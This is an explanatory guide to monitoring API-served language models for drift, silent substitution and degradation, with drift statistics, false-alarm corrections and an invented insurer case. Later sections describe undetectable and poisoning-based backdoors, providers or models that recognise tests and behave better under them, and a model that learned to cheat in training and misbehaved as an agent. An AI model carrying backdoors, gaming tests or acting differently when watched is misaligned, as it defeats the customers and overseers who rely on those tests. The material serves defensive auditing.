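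Testing a model only with reasoning on can also miss a change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before answering, on medical advice that was partly harmful. Its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose, but only with reasoning off. With reasoning on, they were no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. The experiment covered only one small reasoning model, but a customer who sometimes turns reasoning off to save money should test both settings.

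Chat questions may not reveal how a model behaves when it uses tools. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model had learned to cheat in training and then became misaligned in other ways. Further safety training on chat questions made it look safe in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A customer who uses a model as an agent should therefore include some agent tasks in the safety tests.

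Measuring rare behaviour takes many tests. A model that refuses all of 100 harmful requests could still comply with nearly 3% of similar ones. Kaplan gives the example of a model whose rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. By the formula for runs that use different questions, detecting this rise would take about 4,000 questions per run.

Longer conversations may reveal changes that single questions miss. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same API name, which OpenAI could redirect to newer versions. According to Kaplan, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

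### Monitoring live traffic

A company that has built a product on a rented model can also look for *drift* in its ordinary traffic. It can track the length, language and subject of users' requests, how long the answers are, and how often the model refuses or returns something the company's software can't read. Users provide further evidence when they correct an answer, rephrase a question or ask for another try.

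A common drift statistic is the *population stability index* (PSI). The company sorts requests or answers into categories and compares their shares in two periods:

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

where $e_i$ is the share of category $i$ in the earlier period and $a_i$ is its share now. By custom, a value below 0.1 counts as stable and a value above 0.25 as a large shift.

Suppose refusals rise from 10% to 20% of answers. The PSI is

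$$(0.20-0.10)\ln\frac{0.20}{0.10}+(0.80-0.90)\ln\frac{0.80}{0.90}\approx 0.069+0.012=0.081$$

Refusals have doubled, but the population stability index (PSI) is still below the usual alarm threshold of 0.1. The index is even less sensitive to changes in rare events. If harmful answers rose from 1% to 5%, the PSI would be only about 0.07.

The PSI also doesn't account for sample size. A significance test does, and with 1,000 answers in each period, it would leave almost no doubt that a rise in refusals from 10% to 20% was real. But even tiny differences can look significant in a large dataset, as Evidently AI, a company that makes monitoring software, points out. A company would do better to set alarms directly on the rates of refusals and harmful answers, at levels based on the harm each could cause.

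#### Changed model or changed users?

Even a large shift in live traffic doesn't show that the model has changed. Suppose a model refuses 55% of medical questions and 5% of everything else. If medical questions make up 10% of traffic, the overall refusal rate is 10%. If they rise to 30% after a hospital starts using the product, the refusal rate doubles to 20%, although the model treats each question as before. Documentation for the monitoring tool DataEval calls this *covariate shift*, a change in the inputs while the relationship between inputs and outputs stays the same.

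Tracking the inputs helps, because the company would see that medical questions had become more common. But the company can't sort requests finely enough to remove every difference. The new medical questions might be riskier than the old ones, for example. Users also reword requests that a model refuses, so a stricter model can change the inputs.

Repeatedly running a fixed set of prompts helps show whether a rise in refusals comes from the users or the service. If the model still refuses the same share of the set, the rise in live traffic probably came from the users. If it refuses more, something in the service has changed. The set has to include the kinds of request that matter, so the company should occasionally add examples from recent traffic and keep the old ones for comparison.

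Drift in inputs is also a poor guide to the quality of a model's answers, so a company still has to grade some of them. *I ran 580 model-dataset experiments* (2024) tried to estimate models' performance from drift statistics and concluded that it was "almost impossible" to tell from them that a model was degrading.

### What public trackers have found

A customer who can't afford a regression suite can look at public trackers, but frequent testing is also expensive for the people who run them. In 2025, the DailyBench project tested five models four times a day on standard benchmarks. According to Chauvin and colleagues, it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

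The Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes, is a poor substitute for repeated tests because a model's rating depends on the other models in the comparison. A commenter in *Arena AI Model ELO History* explains that a model's rating can fall when newer models join, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

MarginLab's tracker runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code. Because it uses the same program as customers do, it could detect changes to that program like those of early 2026. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change in the pass rate has to reach a certain size to count as statistically significant:

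| Tasks | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 13.8 points |
| 350 (one week) | 4.8 points |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.3 points |

A real change of exactly that size would cross the threshold only about half the time, so a single day's result is of little use unless Claude Code gets much worse.

AI Stupid Level tracks 25 models from six companies. Its *AI drift detection* describes coding tests every four hours, daily tests of reasoning and tool use, and two short checks every hour. If a provider refuses a prompt, the site records a refusal and withholds the score, so that a stricter filter doesn't look like a loss of ability. The site looks for lasting declines with the *Page–Hinkley test*, a relative of CUSUM that adds up how far each day's median score falls below the running average.

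On November 8, 2026, none of the site's 75 detectors, three per model, had fired. This is good evidence that none of the 25 models had a large, lasting decline on the site's tests. It is weaker evidence about how they perform on other work, because the coding score comes from only seven tasks.

The detectors would also be slow to detect small declines. The coding detector ignores the first 0.01 of each day's shortfall and fires when the accumulated remainder reaches 0.30. If scores run from 0 to 1, as these settings suggest, a lasting fall of 5 percentage points would take at least eight days to trigger it. A fall of 2 percentage points would take at least a month and might never trigger it, because the running average would gradually fall too.

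## Investigating an alarm, and what silence does not prove

Most alarms from a large monitoring system will be false unless its operator sets the thresholds with the number of tests in mind.

### False alarms across many endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour, which makes 4,536 tests a day. At a threshold of 1%, about 45 of those tests would raise a false alarm even if no provider changed anything. The researchers measured 0.86 real changes per endpoint per year, or about one every two days across all 189 endpoints, so only about one alarm in 100 would be genuine.

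The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm on a given day below 5%, the operator would set the threshold for each test at 0.05/4,536, or 0.0011%. A test that works by shuffling then needs at least 90,000 shuffles, because 1,000 shuffles can't measure a probability that small. The extra shuffles take computing time but no extra requests.

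The operator can also wait for the alarm to persist. This table compares the rules for a real change that moves the score by three standard deviations, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that each check uses new data:

| Rule | False alarms across 189 endpoints | Average checks to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| One result below 1% | 45 a day | 1.3 |
| Two in a row below 1% | One every two days | 3.1 |
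| Three in a row below 1% | One every seven months | 5.5 |
| One result below 0.0011% | One every 20 days | 9.4 |

For this change, waiting for three results in a row is quicker and less prone to false alarms than the strict threshold. A much larger change would cross the strict threshold at the first check, while the three-in-a-row rule would still take three checks.

A persistently high score means little if successive checks reuse the same data. In the live study, each hourly score compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them, so consecutive scores shared almost all of their data, and a few odd readings could keep the score high for hours. The overlap also delays detection, because replies from after a change fill the latest window only gradually. A change that shifted the log probabilities by 2.0 on average would take about 12 hours to raise the score to the study's minimum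 of 1.0, and a shift of 0.9 would probably never raise it that far.

An operator who can investigate a few alarms a day may prefer to limit the share of alarms that are false. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, from 1995, sorts the day's $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The procedure raises an alarm for the endpoints with the $k$ smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, on average at most a share $q$ of the alarms will be false. With one test per endpoint per day and $q$ at 10%, a single changed endpoint triggers an alarm only if its p-value is about 0.0005 or less. If a host moves ten endpoints to new hardware on the same day, a p-value of about 0.005 or less for each of the ten is enough.

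Some methods limit false alarms over the whole monitoring period. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests a monitor that combines a limited number of human labels with labels from another language model. On a question-answering task, its false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target at every time step. If each of 189 monitors had a 15% chance of ever raising a false alarm, they would raise about 28 in total, fewer than the hourly 1% rule would raise in one day.

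### The order of investigation

The cheapest checks come first, because most investigations will end there:

1. Repeat the test with new samples, some of them at a different time of day. Suppose one alarm in 100 is real and the test catches a real change 75% of the time. An endpoint that fails a second test then has a 43% chance of having changed, and after a third failure the chance is 98%.
2. Compare the request being sent now with the one saved alongside the baseline, including the system prompt, temperature and output limit. An update to the checker's own software can alter any of these, and Miao and colleagues found that even small differences in settings can make an unchanged model fail.
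3. Try another region, another account and another provider, and compare each with its own baseline. If only one has changed, the cause is probably there. If all of them changed together, the developer may have updated the model, or the checker's software may be at fault.
4. Read the provider's changelog, status page and list of redirects for the days around the alarm.
5. Run the regression suite, the fixed set of graded tasks, to find out whether the answers got worse.
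6. Ask the provider, giving the dates, the request identifiers, and answers to the same prompts from before and after.

Using the wrong reference model can also cause a false alarm. Zhu and colleagues cite a bug report about LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer. Its server ignored the requested model name when only one model was running. A checker with this problem could compare an honest endpoint with the wrong reference and blame the provider.

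If several endpoints at one host raise alarms within an hour, the alarms probably have a common cause, so one investigation is enough. The checker shouldn't wait for the provider's reply before deciding what to do, since none of the four companies that Chauvin and colleagues contacted explained the changes. If the new answers could hurt someone, the customer should stop using the endpoint before investigating.

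### An invented case

In this invented case, a Belgian insurer sorts customers' letters with a downloadable model that it rents from a company called Host A. Once a day the insurer sends the model five border inputs, which are prompts where the two most likely next tokens have almost equal probabilities. It also has a suite of 600 letters that its staff have already sorted. The insurer decided in advance that it could accept a fall in accuracy of 2 percentage points.

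The monitor raises an alarm on Monday. The insurer repeats the test that evening and on Tuesday, and the endpoint fails both times. The requests match the saved ones. Host A's endpoint in another region has changed too, but Host B, which serves the same model, still matches its own baseline. Host A's changelog doesn't list a change.

The insurer then runs the suite and finds that accuracy has fallen from 91% to 88%. The model now misses 30 letters it used to sort correctly, and correctly sorts 12 it used to miss. If accuracy hadn't changed, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But the margin of error is about 2 points, so the true fall could be from 1 to 5 points, and the insurer can't be sure that it exceeds the limit. Staff read the 30 new errors and find that 21 are on letters in French, which make up only a fifth of the suite.

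The insurer has four options:

- Continue with Host A and record a new baseline. This would be reasonable if the suite had ruled out a fall of more than 2 points and the errors weren't concentrated in one language.
- Pin the old version, if Host A offers it under a fixed name or on a dedicated endpoint.
- Switch to another host.
- Report the change to Host A as a possible breach of contract, and to a regulator if the law requires it.

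Host A offers no fixed version and hasn't replied by Thursday. Host B scores 91% on the suite, so the insurer switches. It also sends Host A a report of the change, with the dates and test results, and its staff recheck the French letters the model has sorted since Sunday, when the endpoint last passed. With weekly checks, they might have had to recheck another week of letters. The insurer still doesn't know whether Host A quantised the model, but it didn't need to know that to choose a host.

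### Checking that the monitor still works

A monitor can raise no alarms because it has stopped receiving useful data. Cai and colleagues describe an example. Researchers showed that they could reconstruct a model's full set of token scores through *logit bias*, a setting that lets users make chosen tokens more or less likely. Several large providers then removed or restricted the feature. The providers had a legitimate reason to protect their models, but any monitor that used the feature would have lost its data.

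The monitor should therefore raise an alarm when requests fail or a field disappears from the replies. Its operator can also test it from time to time by feeding it answers from a different model. If that doesn't set off an alarm, the absence of alarms about the real endpoint is no evidence that its model is unchanged.

### Partial substitution

Even a working monitor can miss a provider that uses another model for only some requests. If a share $\lambda$ of requests goes to the substitute, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

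$$P_{\text{mixed}}(y\mid x)=(1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{named}}(y\mid x)+\lambda\,P_{\text{sub}}(y\mid x)$$

Subtracting the named model's probability leaves

$$P_{\text{mixed}}(y\mid x)-P_{\text{named}}(y\mid x)=\lambda\left[P_{\text{sub}}(y\mid x)-P_{\text{named}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

With a 20% share, every difference in probability is a fifth as large as with full substitution. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so the checker needs about $5^2$, or 25, times as many. For an audit that takes 250 requests when the substitution is complete:

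| Share sent to the substitute | Samples needed | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1× | 250 |
| 50% | 4× | 1,000 |
| 20% | 25× | 6,250 |
| 5% | 400× | 100,000 |

The penalty is smaller if the substitute sometimes gives answers that the named model never gives. If the substitute handles 20% of requests and half of its answers are of this kind, one request in ten will return such an answer on average, and 30 requests have a 96% chance of including at least one. A checker who can find prompts that elicit these answers should use them.

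Cai and colleagues measured how much partial substitution weakens the model equality test, which compares two sets of answers. They mixed answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from 8-bit copies of the same models. When the 8-bit copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test, run at a 5% threshold, rejected the mixture only about 5% of the time, no more often than it would have rejected the genuine model. An 8-bit copy is especially hard to detect, so the test would probably do better if the provider mixed in an unrelated model.

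The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues detects some mixtures better than the equality test does. On a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2 9B, its power averaged 0.392 over all shares, against 0.214 for the equality test. Since a larger share is easier to detect, these averages mean that the rank-based test caught a 20% share at most about half the time, and the equality test at most about a quarter. For hidden system prompts that told Mistral 7B to ignore its safety rules, the rank-based test's power averaged about 0.89, so it must have detected a 20% share at least 45% of the time.

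A checker who has fingerprints of the likely substitutes can also estimate the share. In the simulations by Miao and colleagues, the typical error fell below 2 percentage points with 500 answers to each of five prompts. A checker could also use the method to test a provider's stated policy, such as using a particular fallback model only when its servers are overloaded. However, the simulations treated the stored fingerprints as exact. On a real service, errors in the fingerprints would add to the error in the estimate.

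If the provider substitutes a steady share of requests, pooling audits over time makes the substitution easier to detect. A customer who runs a 250-request audit every day would have 6,250 answers to test together after 25 days. If the provider substitutes only at busy hours or for certain subjects, the customer has to collect samples at those hours and on those subjects.

### When the provider recognises the test

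A provider could recognise test requests and send them to the genuine model while sending other customers' requests to a cheaper one. The tests would then accurately measure a model that other customers don't get. Volkswagen admitted to something similar in 2015. Software in its diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

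Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider would take a considerable risk by giving test prompts special treatment. Doing so could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and its discovery would damage the provider's reputation more than an unannounced update would. These risks should deter a large company with a reputation to protect, but they are less likely to deter an anonymous reseller that can close and reopen under another name.

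For a model, the equivalent of an ordinary road is ordinary, varied traffic sent from normal accounts. Zhu and colleagues designed their test to blend in with such traffic, but they haven't checked whether a provider could still recognise it, perhaps from how the prompts relate to one another. Miao and colleagues also leave open how their method would deal with a provider that recognises the test.

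Checking a model with ordinary traffic costs much more than using one-token tests. At the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues used, a 200-token question with a 300-token answer costs about 0.4 cents, so sending 100 a day would cost about $150 a year, roughly a thousand times as much as their hourly one-token check. Ordinary questions are also less likely to reveal small changes, because the checker hasn't chosen them for that purpose. If every question is new, the checker has no earlier answers to compare with and needs a trusted model that can answer the same questions.

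A company can reduce the cost by saving a random sample of its real requests and answers, then sending some of the requests again months later. The requests may contain customers' private information, so the company needs permission to keep and reuse them.

It can also write new questions that are similar to those in a public benchmark and equally difficult. If an endpoint does much better on the public questions than on the new ones, the provider may be giving the public ones special treatment. A more innocent explanation is that the developer trained the model on the public questions. Attestation, in which secure hardware reports what it has loaded, avoids the problem if it covers every request.

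### Rare behaviour

An honest provider can also serve a model with a fault that tests almost never trigger. If a fault appears once in every $1/p$ prompts on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ random prompts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a fault is triggered once in 10,000 prompts, a tester needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of triggering it. With 10,000 prompts, the chance is only 63%. At the prices above, 30,000 questions and answers would cost about $126, but a person or program would also have to recognise the fault. A service that handles a million such prompts a day would produce the fault about 100 times.

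These figures apply only if the test prompts resemble real use. A fault that appears only in answers about Portuguese inheritance tax may be common at one law firm and never appear in a million general test prompts. Seeing a rare fault once also doesn't show that the model has changed, because the old version may have had the same fault without anyone noticing. To find out, the checker has to compare how often the fault occurs in each version, which takes far more than 30,000 prompts.

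Random testing will almost never find a trigger that someone chose to be hard to guess. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, a random five-token sequence has a one in $10^{25}$ chance of matching it.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with secret knowledge change a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company adds a backdoor that the bank's accuracy tests don't detect, then sells applicants a way to get approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount they ask for.

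The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A hidden part of the classifier checks small details of each application for a valid signature and changes the decision if it finds one. For every other application, the classifier gives the same decision as the original.

Let $h$ be the original classifier and $\tilde h$ the one with the backdoor. The theorem states that for every efficient algorithm $A$ that can send queries to both,

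$$\Pr\left[A\text{ finds an input }x\text{ with }h(x)\neq\tilde h(x)\right]\le\mathrm{negl}(n)$$

where $n$ measures the length of the secret key and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $n$. With a long enough key, the chance of finding a difference is practically zero. Even someone who has seen several applications that use the backdoor can't make a new one.

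The theorem assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, that the tester has realistic computing power, and that the tester can only send queries. Someone who inspected the classifier's code or weights might find the signature check. For two simpler kinds of model, which use randomly generated features, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even a tester with the complete model and its training data can't find the backdoor. Those proofs rest on other mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are hard, and they don't cover the large language models that people use through an API.

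Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions. This conclusion is too broad for testers who can inspect the model, because the proofs that cover them apply only to particular training methods. But it is a serious limit for customers who can only send queries. A trusted copy of the original model wouldn't help these customers, because the theorem holds even when the tester has access to one.

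The theorem shows that such backdoors are possible, not that anyone has put one in a commercial model. An attacker might also use a cruder method that leaves traces, such as adding the backdoor by further training. This slightly changes many of the model's weights, so a monitor that tracks log probabilities might detect the update. The monitor wouldn't detect a backdoor that was already there when monitoring began.

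Attackers often plant backdoors by *poisoning*, which means adding training examples that teach the model to respond to a trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels on those examples can't protect the backdoor with cryptography. Ordinary training has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, so the attacker can't install a backdoor whose rule is too hard to learn. If training can learn the rule, a defender who has the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by running the same training.

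Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this result. When the secret was simple enough for the attacker's training to work, the defender could also reconstruct the rule. When the secret made the rule as hard as a standard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

The two results are compatible, because Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker alter the model directly or choose the random numbers used in training. Kaneko's defender also needs the model's weights and examples of the trigger, perhaps from an earlier incident, and an API customer usually has neither.

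### When the model suspects a test

A model may itself behave differently under test, even if the provider treats every request alike. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. If that recognition changes what the model does, good behaviour in tests may not match behaviour in use. On the related problem of monitoring, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

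Anthropic looked for this effect inside Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results in the Mythos 5.2 system card. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and another model scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

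These percentages don't show whether the model behaved better or worse because it suspected a test. In cheema's view, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The company encourages Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but without that estimate outsiders can't tell how well this has worked.

The effect could mislead someone comparing two versions. Suppose both misbehave in 2% of real cases and never when they suspect a test. If the old version suspects half the tests, its measured rate is 1%. If the new one suspects 95% of them, its measured rate is 0.1%, so it looks ten times safer although nothing has improved for users. Neither a signed model file nor a proof of which model answered would reveal this. A company can reduce the problem by also grading a random sample of answers from real use.
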